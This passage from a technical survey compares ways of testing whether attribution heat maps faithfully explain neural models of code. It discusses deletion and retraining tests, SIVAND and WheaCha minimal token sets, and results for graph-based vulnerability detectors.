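Detector A's heat map beats a random ranking by more than detector B's does, even though B's has the higher comprehensiveness (0.60, against 0.50 for A). Removing two random tokens lowers A's prediction by only 0.05 but lowers B's by 0.55, because B reacts strongly to any missing tokens. The advantage over random is therefore 0.45 on A and 0.05 on B. The advantage in sufficiency is also larger on A (0.10, against 0.70 for random tokens) than on B (0.60 against 0.65).

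DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random rankings alongside those for every method, and some comparisons were almost as close as the one for detector B. In one test, a model that combined BERT with an LSTM checked factual claims against a text. Attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random scores, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. LIME did much better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014.

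The sufficiency of random scores also varied greatly between tasks. It was 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on pairs of sentences, so 0.122 would have been a good result on either. Readers need the random value for the same task to tell whether a published value is good.

### Lost evidence or a strange input

Detector B might react to any missing token because it was trained only on complete functions. A function with deleted tokens is out of distribution, so the model's response may have little to do with the evidence those tokens carried.

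Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the fullest account of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reject its simplest form, arguing that for a single trained model the cause of the fall is clear, since the experimenter changed only the tokens. They are concerned instead that the training data never determined how the model should respond to such inputs, so the response depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

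They illustrate this with a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which the classifier never saw in training. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.50 and the other 0.90. Removing "great" then lowers the prediction by 0.45 in one model and by 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

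The problem's severity depends on how the experimenter removes tokens. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random tokens in five ways and compared how accurate BERT and a related transformer, RoBERTa, remained. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to them. For BERT on short film reviews, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Averaging predictions over likely replacement words keeps the text natural, but accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best option. That comparison is less clear, because replacement words can add misleading evidence as well as fill a gap.

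Warnecke and colleagues replaced deleted tokens with zero vectors when testing their LSTM vulnerability detector. The results for transformers may not apply to an LSTM, but zero vectors could also favor Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, because that method measures contributions relative to the same zero vectors that the test inserts. For an Android malware detector, Warnecke and colleagues instead replaced instructions with a no-op, a legal instruction that does nothing. Source code has few such neutral substitutes for a single token.

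Choosing a better replacement for deleted content may not fully prevent unnatural inputs. In tests on images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that removed information most effectively also pushed images out of the training distribution faster. Filling the gaps with content from an image-generating model did not solve the problem.

### Holes in programs

Deletions can do more damage to code than to prose. A film review missing a word is usually still readable, but a function missing a closing bracket does not compile. Removing `len` from `memcpy(buf, src, len)` leaves the call without an argument. A token-based model still returns a probability for such text, although it may never have trained on anything like it. Some tools cannot build a code graph from broken source, so experimenters delete nodes from a finished graph instead.

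Deleting a node also deletes its edges. In `len = strlen(src); memcpy(buf, src, len);`, data flows from the call to `strlen` through `len` to the copy. If the prediction falls when the node for `len` is deleted, the model may have used that variable or the connection between the two calls. The number of nodes can also matter. ReVeal adds up its node vectors before making a prediction, so removing any fifth of the nodes can change the total considerably.

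A deletion can also create a new flaw. Removing `p = malloc(n);` from a safe function leaves later lines using a pointer that doesn't point to valid memory. If a detector then changes its answer to "vulnerable", the new answer may be correct for the edited program. A deletion test would count the change as evidence that the original "safe" prediction depended on the `malloc` line.

Deleting whole statements avoids some of the syntax errors. Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) made an early comparison of attention with statement deletion in *AutoFocus*. They collected 1,023 Java programs that implemented ten sorting algorithms and trained a graph network with an attention layer to recognize the algorithm. Its accuracy was 85%. They then deleted statements one at a time and compared the change in the model's confidence with each statement's attention score. The average correlation within a program was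 0.65 (standard deviation 0.26). They acknowledged that deletions could leave variables undeclared, but the network could still process the damaged graphs.

They took the correlation as support for using attention to interpret the network. But part of it could come from the size of the statements. Deleting a loop also deleted everything inside it, and a statement's attention score was the sum of the scores beneath it in the syntax tree. Large statements would therefore tend to have both high attention and large effects. Using the number of tokens in each statement as a baseline would show how much the attention scores add.

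Matched removals can control for such effects. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) removes equal numbers of components from a language model, starting with the highest-ranked in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, and compares the damage. Any damage that removal causes regardless of which components are chosen affects both runs and cancels out. When components were removed at random, the difference in damage was near zero or negative, so the procedure did not create a gap by itself.

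The same design would work for code, provided that the two sets of deletions are equally disruptive. The test should therefore compare removing `memcpy` with removing another function name in a similar position, since removing a comma or bracket disrupts the program differently.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. The experimenter removes the highest-scored 10% of the input from every example, trains a new model on what remains and tests it on examples altered the same way. Repeating this for 20%, 30% and so on gives a curve of performance against the amount removed. If the scores identified important information, performance should fall faster than after random removals.

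This test can be misleading when the input contains duplicated evidence. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained model can still recognize the sentiment from "liked" after "great" is removed. A heat map that correctly highlighted "great" for the original model would then appear to be wrong.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this with a recursive version of ROAR. After each round, they compute new scores from the retrained model, mask the next 10% of tokens and train again. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which is then masked in the next round. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features among sixteen, the recursive test matched the ideal order of removal, unlike ordinary ROAR.

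To summarize a curve in one number, they measure its distance from the curve for random masking. If $b(u)$ is performance after masking a random fraction $u$ of the tokens and $p(u)$ is performance after masking the highest-scored fraction, the result is in effect

$$\frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(u) - p(u)\,]\,du}{\int_0^1 [\,b(u) - b(1)\,]\,du}.$$

A method would score 100% if masking its top tokens immediately reduced performance to the level of a fully masked input. Zero means that it did no better than random masking. The table gives this percentage for a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and for RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs:

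| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Short film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
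| Stories, one fact needed | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Stories, two facts needed | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| Stories, three facts needed | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best throughout, and the ranking could change with the architecture. On sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients did worse than random masking for the LSTM but had the highest score for RoBERTa. On the stories that required three facts, it did worse than random masking for RoBERTa, though with large uncertainty. Madsen and colleagues used a zero baseline, which had also done poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests, so a different baseline might have improved some of these results. Even so, a good result for one architecture is weak evidence that the same method will work on another, and none of these datasets contained code.

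### What retraining can and cannot test

ROAR measures how well a new model does without the removed tokens, which may not show what the original model needed. For example, a detector that relied on `strcpy` might learn to do almost as well from `strlen` after retraining on functions without `strcpy`. Ordinary ROAR would then count a correct heat map as a failure. The recursive version could find `strlen`, but it would use scores from retrained models, so it would no longer be testing the original heat map. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model.

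The removals can also reveal the correct label. Suppose every function in a dataset calls `strcpy`, but the heat maps highlight the call only in vulnerable functions. After masking, `strcpy` remains only in safe functions, so a retrained model can label every function correctly by checking whether the name is still there.

This can happen because experimenters usually compute the scores for the correct label, so the choice of tokens depends on that label. Madsen and colleagues saw a likely case in the stories that required three facts, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly once they had masked 60% of the tokens. They argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is, because leakage raises the retrained model's performance, whereas a faithful method should lower it.

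Even when identical placeholders hide the tokens, the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the shape of deleted image regions can leak the label in this way, as shown with ROAD, a later test that fills in the deleted content instead of retraining the model. In code, a gap the length of a function call could reveal the label if it appeared mostly in vulnerable examples.

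### Training one model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues propose training the model to handle deletions before explaining its predictions. During training, they add a copy of each example with most of its tokens removed at random and keep the original label. They can then test heat maps on that same model without retraining it for each one. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with deletions rose by as much as 22.9 points.

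This training also changed the deletion scores, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated some of them. Among other methods, Hase and colleagues tested random search, which tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best deletion score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the token sets it found scored 55.8 points on comprehensiveness for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. A search can more easily find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the model has not learned to handle missing tokens.

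Random search is also a hard baseline for heat maps to beat. It had better sufficiency than LIME, the best scoring method in the main experiments, in nine of ten comparisons. Therefore, at least by this measure, the tokens LIME highlighted were often far from the best set of that size.

When a vulnerability detector is trained on masked functions that keep their original labels, the mask may cover the only unsafe call. The detector then learns to predict "vulnerable" from whatever remains, such as variable names or coding style. Training with masks might therefore make deletion tests more reliable while leading the detector to rely on worse evidence. It also produces a new detector, whose heat maps do not explain a detector already in use.

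### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of each token's embedding instead of removing whole tokens. If token $i$ has embedding $x_i$ and a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the altered embedding is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i),$$

where each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. For comprehensiveness $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its entries and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so high-scored tokens keep most of their entries. The test uses the sizes of all the scores and needs no cut-off.

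Zhao and Aletras checked how often each measure rated a real attribution method above random scores, using five methods on four English datasets. Soft erasure raised that share from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency, but chance alone would give 50% if there were no ties. The check also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random scores, which a deletion test is supposed to determine.

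The results of soft erasure also depend on the size of the scores. A method that gave every token a score of 0.9 would erase about 90% of the input in the comprehensiveness test and keep about 90% in the sufficiency test, so it could do well on both without distinguishing between tokens. The scores therefore need a common scale before soft erasure can compare methods fairly. Partly erased embeddings are not real tokens either, so soft erasure may reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs without eliminating it.

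### Agreement and validity

The two-part definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats unfamiliar inputs as a reason to reject the test itself. Its validity condition rules out interventions for which training did not prepare the model. Its agreement condition limits the error in the effects that the scores predict to a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

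where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the output logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply.

Agreement is stricter than an ordinary deletion test. Suppose `memcpy` scores 1.5 and `len` scores 0.5, so the predicted fall in the logit from masking both is 2.0. With a tolerance of 0.2, an actual fall of 2.1 passes and one of 3.5 fails. Under comprehensiveness, the larger fall would count as the better result, even though it is much larger than predicted.

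The developers apply the definition to Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore text with anything from none to all of its tokens masked. They compute occlusion scores by replacing tokens with a mask. For single tokens, the scores agree exactly with the measured effects, because each score is the effect of masking that token. Agreement can still fail for groups of tokens, because occlusion misses duplicated evidence. If either of two unsafe calls is enough for the prediction, masking one alone changes nothing, so the scores wrongly imply that masking both will also change nothing.

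Most code models satisfy validity only in part, if at all. CodeBERT's pretraining included masks, but its fine-tuning usually does not. LSTM detectors and code-graph networks are often not trained on inputs with gaps. Deletion tests on these models can still compare two rankings if the removals are equally disruptive, but the size of the drop does not reliably measure how much evidence the model lost.

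## Necessary and sufficient tokens compared with highlighted ones

A deletion test removes the tokens that a heat map highlights and measures the effect. An experimenter can also start by searching a program for the tokens that the prediction needs, then check whether a heat map highlights them. The search produces a definite set of tokens, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a score threshold. But a prediction can "need" tokens in two senses, which may pick out different tokens.

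### Two meanings of "needed"

A set of tokens is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those tokens alone. It is necessary if removing it from the program changes the prediction. A sufficient or necessary set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same property.

Suppose a detector looks for two unsafe calls. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the calls are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the score for "vulnerable" be

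$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab,$$

which is 1 if the function contains at least one of the calls. For a function with both, $a = b = 1$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is also 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline raises both inputs together and gives

$$s_a = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

and the same for $b$. The Shapley values are also ½, because whichever call comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

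Deleting either call leaves the score at 1, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient by itself. The only necessary set is the pair. A second detector, with the score $ab$, reports a flaw only when both calls are present, and its sets are the other way round:

| | Either call is enough: $a + b - ab$ | Both calls are required: $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
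| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |

A developer who removed one call would still get a warning from the first detector but not from the second. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't show this difference. Gradients and occlusion do, but they give both calls a score of zero for the first detector, which suggests that neither call matters.

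### Delta debugging and SIVAND

Finding the smallest sufficient set by trying every combination is impractical, since a function of 50 tokens has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Delta debugging is a faster search that Zeller and Hildebrandt developed for shrinking inputs that make software fail. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, adapted it to code models in a tool called SIVAND, which replaces "the software still fails" with "the model still makes the same prediction". The procedure is as follows:

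1. Split the program into two parts and run the model on each part alone. If one of them keeps the prediction, start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and run the model on what remains. If the prediction survives, continue with the remainder.
3. If neither step works, double the number of parts and repeat.
4. Stop when the parts are single tokens and the model changes its prediction whichever one is missing.

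The result is "1-minimal", meaning that no single token can be removed without making the set insufficient. A smaller sufficient set may still exist, because removing two or three tokens together might work even if removing any one of them does not. The result can also depend on the order of the search. For the detector with the score $a + b - ab$, delta debugging tries $a$ first and stops because it is sufficient. If the calls appeared in the opposite order, it would return $b$.

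Rabin and colleagues show how SIVAND reduced an Android method that code2vec had correctly named `onCreate`. In this example it removed individual characters as well as tokens:

| Step | Probability of `onCreate` | Remaining code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | the whole method |
| 10 | 0.99 | both calls, with `super` cut to `s` and the arguments shortened |
| 18 | 0.46 | the `onCreate` call with a shorter argument, and no `setContentView` |
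| 27 | 0.86 | the `onCreate` call with a one-letter argument |
| 29 | 0.79 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` |

The model has to predict the name in the header, so its remaining clue is the call to a method of the same name. A Java programmer can tell from the original call, `super.onCreate`, that the method overrides one in a parent class. Code2vec still predicted the name without `super` or the call to `setContentView`, which is a sign of Android code. It therefore did not need these clues, though it may have used them in the original program.

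Rabin and colleagues applied SIVAND to four models. The recurrent model in their experiments uses gated recurrent units, and the table gives averages for correct predictions:

| Model | Task | Removable tokens removed | Overlap with top attention tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | method naming | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| code2seq | method naming | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Recurrent | variable misuse | 93.6% | no attention |
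| Transformer | variable misuse | 89.4% | 85.9% |

The percentages for the two tasks are not comparable. The naming models accept only code that parses, while the variable misuse models need every occurrence of a variable to remain, because any of them could be the bug or the repair. The parser may have limited the naming reductions more than the models did. For code2vec, SIVAND tried an average of 351 candidates per program. Only 37 of them parsed, and 34 of those kept the prediction, so many of the remaining tokens are probably brackets and other syntax that code2vec did not need.

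This also makes the overlap with attention hard to interpret. SIVAND kept roughly 38% of the tokens for code2vec, so a random selection of the same size would overlap with them by about 38%, compared with 64% for attention. For the transformer, the reduced programs consisted mostly of variable names that SIVAND was not allowed to remove. A model that attended to variable names would produce a high overlap even if it used only one or two of them.

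The reductions show how little code can be enough for a prediction, but not whether the model relied on the same code in the complete program. Programs could be reduced about as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was correct (64.8% against 62.9% on average), so a small sufficient set doesn't indicate that a prediction is right. The prediction may also stay the same because it is the model's default for unfamiliar code. If a detector labels every unfamiliar fragment "vulnerable", SIVAND can delete almost everything from a vulnerable function, and whatever remains will look like the reason for the prediction. Running the model on an empty or random fragment of the same size would reveal such a default.

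Different models can also have different sufficient sets for the same bug. In a Python function that passed `mtime` where it should have passed `name`, the recurrent model needed code around the incorrect call. The transformer kept more of a later assignment to `mtime`, which is suspicious because the program had already used the variable. Either piece of code could be a reasonable clue. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well for models that use properties such as the number of lines, which no small set of tokens can represent.

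### When removing tokens raises confidence

In the `onCreate` example, the probability fell to 0.46 and then rose to 0.86 as SIVAND removed more of the code, so some of the removed characters had evidently been lowering it. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects systematically in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*. They define distractors as tokens whose removal changes the predicted probability by at least 0.1 without changing the prediction. Despite the name, this includes tokens that support the prediction, since removing them lowers the probability.

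For one method, removing the variable name `otherCast` and a dot raised code2seq's confidence from 0.324 to 0.442. For another, removing `throw` and `new` lowered it from 0.863 to 0.752. The table shows how many of 1,000 programs had at least one change of this size in each direction during the reduction:

| Model | Task | At least one rise | At least one fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | vulnerability detection | 42.1% | 43.5% |
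| Convolutional | vulnerability detection | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| code2vec | method naming | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| code2seq | method naming | 44.9% | 72.7% |
| Recurrent | variable misuse | 85.0% | 93.5% |
| Transformer | variable misuse | 79.8% | 95.3% |
| CodeBERT | code search | 28.5% | 34.4% |

Rises in confidence were therefore common in every model. Each rise is measured between a partly reduced program and an even smaller one, so some may come from the strange input rather than from evidence in the original program. For example, a leftover variable name may lower confidence only because the reduction has already removed its declaration.

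CodeBERT had the fewest changes in confidence. Rabin and colleagues suggest that it relies more heavily on individual tokens than the other models. But their measure ignores removals that change the prediction, so few changes in confidence could mean either that removing a single token often changes the model's prediction or that the model hardly reacts to any single token.

These rises matter for any search for necessary or sufficient tokens. A model is monotonic if a sufficient set of tokens stays sufficient when more of the original program is added to it. It lacks this property if the added tokens can outweigh the evidence in the set. Delta debugging can then stop too early, because removing any single token makes the program fail the test even though a much smaller program would pass.

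### WheaCha's four conditions

WheaCha, the method from which the earlier `addItem` example comes, adds a test of necessity. Wang and colleagues call the tokens responsible for a prediction the "wheat" and the rest of the program the "chaff". The wheat has to meet four conditions:

- **Constituent:** its tokens come from the program and appear in the same order.
- **Sufficient:** the model makes the same prediction from the wheat alone.
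- **Necessary:** the model makes a different prediction when the wheat is missing from the program.
- **Minimum:** no set with fewer tokens meets the other three conditions.

Wang and colleagues prove that every prediction has at least one such set. In their setting, the whole method body meets the first three conditions, and a program has only finitely many smaller sets, so there must be a smallest set that meets them. The proof does not show that only one set has that size.

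Their tool, HuoYan, searches in two steps. The first, Reduce, breaks the method into statements and tests them one at a time, then in pairs and then in threes, until a combination is both sufficient and necessary. This is fast because the combination is usually small. In an early version of the study, which examined more than fifteen million Java methods, it never needed more than three statements. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, removing statements one by one, which produced the same final set as HuoYan in fewer than 9% of the test methods. In the others HuoYan's set was smaller, because the simpler approach often removed a key statement early, and more of the remaining statements were then needed to replace it.

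The second step, Mutate, goes through the syntax tree of the remaining statements and tries to delete each part or replace it with a word outside the model's vocabulary. It keeps a change if both conditions still hold. Replacement can show that a model depends on the form of an expression but not on every name in it. For example, a model might depend on the code reading some field of `foo`, but not on the field's name.

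For the `addItem` method, Reduce selects the statement `mItems.add(position, genItem());`. Mutate then removes both arguments, which leaves `mItems.add();`. To test whether `mItems.add();` is necessary, HuoYan has to remove `mItems.add` from the original method but keep the arguments, so it attaches `position` and `genItem()` directly to the method body. The resulting program is unusual, so unfamiliar inputs can also be a problem for the necessity test.

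None of the five tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores is in the defining set. One of the five is `mItems`, but it comes from a different line than the `mItems` in the set. If WheaCha is right about what the network used, a developer who looked only at those five tokens would have missed all of it.

Wang and colleagues also ran delta debugging on this method, testing both conditions at each step. The search stopped at five tokens (`size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`) because removing any one of them made the rest insufficient. Removing `size`, `return` and `position` together would have left the two that WheaCha found. Delta debugging can miss a smaller set in this way when monotonicity does not hold.

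### What the sets contain

In the later version of the preprint, Wang and colleagues applied HuoYan to four models. Code2vec and seq-GNN, which combines a sequence model with a graph network, predict method names. GGNN is the type of graph network that Allamanis and colleagues used for variable misuse, and CodeBERT writes summaries. The sets for all four models consisted mainly of simple syntax or individual names. HuoYan took less than twenty seconds per program on average.

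The early version gives detailed sizes for a partly different group of models, all of which predict method names. The first three columns show the average number of tokens in a set for three collections of Java code, and the last shows how often, in the smallest collection, each statement in the set came down to a single identifier:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Identifiers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
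| code2vec | 8.5 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 59.3% |
| code2seq | 8.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 52.9% |
| seq-GNN | 7.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 77.6% |

Seq-GNN's graphs include data-flow edges, but HuoYan found that the network needed them for only 0.67% of predictions in the smallest collection. This is surprisingly low, since access to data-flow information is supposed to be the model's main advantage. However, the result applies to minimal sets, which favor short explanations. If a name and a data-flow edge each support a prediction, the search could discard the edge even though the network used both.

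A name can dominate a model's prediction. In one example, code2seq needed only the return type `void`, a parameter called `message` and the identifier `what` to predict `handleMessage`. It still predicted `handleMessage` after Wang and colleagues inserted a complete bubble sort into the method, even though it had named the same routine correctly when the sort stood alone.

These tests, like SIVAND's, run the models on fragments unlike their training data. To check whether this distorted the results, Wang and colleagues retrained the models, as ROAR does for the same reason. The retrained models agreed with WheaCha's sets in 92.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model, and with SIVAND's in only 37.8% to 46.2%. This is good evidence that WheaCha's sets do not just reflect how one network reacts to broken code. The comparison puts SIVAND at a disadvantage, because it was not designed to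 find necessary tokens. And because a retrained model is a new model, the agreement shows which tokens such networks tend to use but cannot confirm what the original network did with a particular program.

### How often heat maps recover the sets

Wang and colleagues then tested Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention on 79,208 programs whose sets had passed the retraining check. They took the highest-scoring tokens, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and counted how often these included every token in the set. Attention did best by a wide margin up to the top 70%, and its top 10% included the whole set for a good share of programs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP had similar results up to the top 50%, and above that SHAP did better. Even the top 90% of tokens by Integrated Gradients included the whole set for only 23% to 30% of programs.

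A random ranking is a useful comparison here. If a set has seven tokens, about the average for seq-GNN, a random 90% of the program includes all of them with a probability of about

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

Integrated Gradients therefore did much worse than random scores would have on sets of this size. The exact figure for random scores is uncertain because the set sizes come from a different version of the study. For sets of ten tokens it is 35%, so Integrated Gradients may have been only slightly worse than chance for some models. Variation in set size also raises the figure, because small sets are easy to cover. If half the sets had one token and half had thirteen, the average would still be seven, but random scores would cover 58% of them.

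A method that merely ignored the model should do about as well as chance. A result well below chance means that needed tokens were especially likely to be in the lowest-scored 10%. The sign of the scores could explain this. In the following made-up example, the model needs `items` and `add`:

| Token | Score | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items` | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
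| `log` | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| six other tokens | 0.01 to 0.06 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 10 |
| `size` | −0.07 | 9 | 4 |
| `add` | −0.40 | 10 | 1 |

The top 90% of tokens by signed score contains every token except `add`, so the method fails. The top 20% by absolute value contains exactly the two tokens in the set. Integrated Gradients therefore identifies the right tokens but gives one of them the wrong sign, or at least a sign that does not match the effect of removing it.

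Wang and colleagues say they selected the "highest" scores, and the scores they list for `addItem` are all positive, which is consistent with a signed ranking. A signed ranking would leave out tokens with large negative scores, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP can produce but attention cannot. Attention did best, which fits the idea that signed ranking lowered the other methods' results but doesn't prove it. Repeating the count with absolute values would show whether Integrated Gradients had really missed the necessary and sufficient tokens. Wang and colleagues also used a zero baseline, which may have lowered the results for Integrated Gradients.

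The measure is strict, because missing one token counts the same as missing them all. Suppose a program has seven needed tokens whose ranks are independent. A method that put each one in the top 90% with a probability of 84% would cover the whole set only 30% of the time, and a probability of 95% would raise that to 70%. Coverage of 23% to 30% is therefore compatible with the selection including most of the needed tokens, although a selection of nearly the whole program should include most of them anyway.

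The measure is impossible to satisfy when the set has more tokens than the selection. For example, the top 10% of a 50-token function is five tokens, which cannot contain a set of seven. A more informative test would select as many top-scoring tokens as the set contains, report the fraction that match, and compare it with the fraction for random scores. For a set of seven in a 50-token function, random scores would match 14% on average.

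Wang and colleagues reached a similar overall conclusion in their 2023 version, which added two methods designed for code. These were SIVAND and the method from *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), which replaces a few tokens with plausible alternatives and looks for replacements that change the prediction. They reported that neither method precisely recovered the wheat, and neither did Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

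### Whether the minimal set is the right answer

A heat map counts as wrong in this comparison if it disagrees with WheaCha, so the comparison's value depends on whether WheaCha's set is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they expected attribution methods to do poorly because they use a different criterion of importance. Integrated Gradients divides up a change in output, while WheaCha looks for the smallest set that passes two yes-or-no tests. Attribution scores could therefore be accurate by their own definition and still not match WheaCha's set.

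The set {a, b} is the only one that is both necessary and sufficient for the detector with the score $a + b - ab$, which accepts either call, and for the detector with the score $ab$, which requires both. WheaCha would therefore give the same explanation for both models, as Integrated Gradients does. Listing the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal necessary sets separately would distinguish them.

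The smallest set may not be unique either. Suppose a model predicts "vulnerable" when at least two of three warning signs are present, and a function contains all three. Any two signs are sufficient, and they are also necessary, since removing them leaves only one. Three pairs therefore meet all four of WheaCha's conditions, and the tool will report whichever it finds first. If it reports the first and second signs, a heat map that highlights the second and third counts as a failure, although it describes the model equally well.

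The `addItem` method contains a real case of competing evidence. While searching it, Wang and colleagues tested a fragment that included `genItem`, `log` and the string `"add item"` but not `mItems.add`. The network still predicted `addItem`, unsurprisingly given the string. They rejected the fragment as sufficient but not necessary, because the network also predicted `addItem` when they removed the fragment from the method. Integrated Gradients had given `log` its third-highest score. By WheaCha's standard that was a mistake, but `log` does belong to a group of tokens that is enough for the network to predict `addItem`.

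The same search shows that the rejected fragment isn't simply irrelevant. Removing `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and one `position` changed the network's prediction, even though the fragment with `log` and the string was still in the program. That fragment was enough alone, but not when the first half of the method accompanied it. The earlier lines must have counted against `addItem`, or at least in favor of another name. The tokens needed for the prediction therefore depend on which others are present, so a single set cannot describe them.

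For these reasons, WheaCha's sets are better as evidence about specific edits than as a complete account of a prediction. They show that the model gives the same answer with only these tokens and a different answer without them. A heat map that gives `mItems.add` no weight has therefore left out something that can change the prediction, but one that also highlights `log` isn't necessarily wrong. A fairer test would collect several minimal sets for each program and check whether the highlighted tokens belong to any of them, though the search would take longer.

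Even a correct set may not help a developer much. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues used the sets to find similar training examples and asked 32 data scientists to rate the results. The data scientists rated the explanations' accuracy 4.5 out of 5, but their own comfort with using the model only 3.1. Several said an accurate explanation is little help when the model seems to rely on almost random features of the text. In a more demanding test in the published version, people used explanations to identify models with known defects, such as mislabeled training data. They were far more accurate with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

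That is stronger evidence than favorable ratings, because the researchers knew which models were defective. Newer work on language models has also relied on users' impressions. *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code* (2025) introduces CodeQ, a method that identifies the parts of the input behind code completions and generated tests. Participants in its user study said CodeQ showed a causal relationship between a model's input and output.

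## Results for recurrent, transformer and graph models of code

Most experiments on attribution for source code use vulnerability detectors, partly because a security patch shows which lines needed changing. Three studies from 2021 to 2024 tested graph and recurrent detectors. There is less evidence on transformers, and most of it is from 2025 and 2026.

### Twelve methods on three graph detectors

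Ganz and colleagues ran twelve attribution methods on three graph networks. Devign was trained on C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, ReVeal on flaws in Chromium and Debian, and BGNN4VD on Java projects such as Tomcat. For each method, they removed between 1% and 75% of the highest-scored nodes and summarized the loss in performance as the area under a curve, where a larger area indicates a better method. They measured performance by accuracy for ReVeal and BGNN4VD, and by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for Devign.

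| Method | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
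| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Class activation mapping (CAM) weights each node's vector in the last layer by its connection to the predicted label. GradCAM uses gradients as the weights instead, and excitation backpropagation follows only positive weights backward through the network.

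A different method came first on each detector. CAM was the only method to beat random scores on ReVeal, but on BGNN4VD it tied for last and did clearly worse than random. Choosing a method for BGNN4VD based on the ReVeal results would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst.

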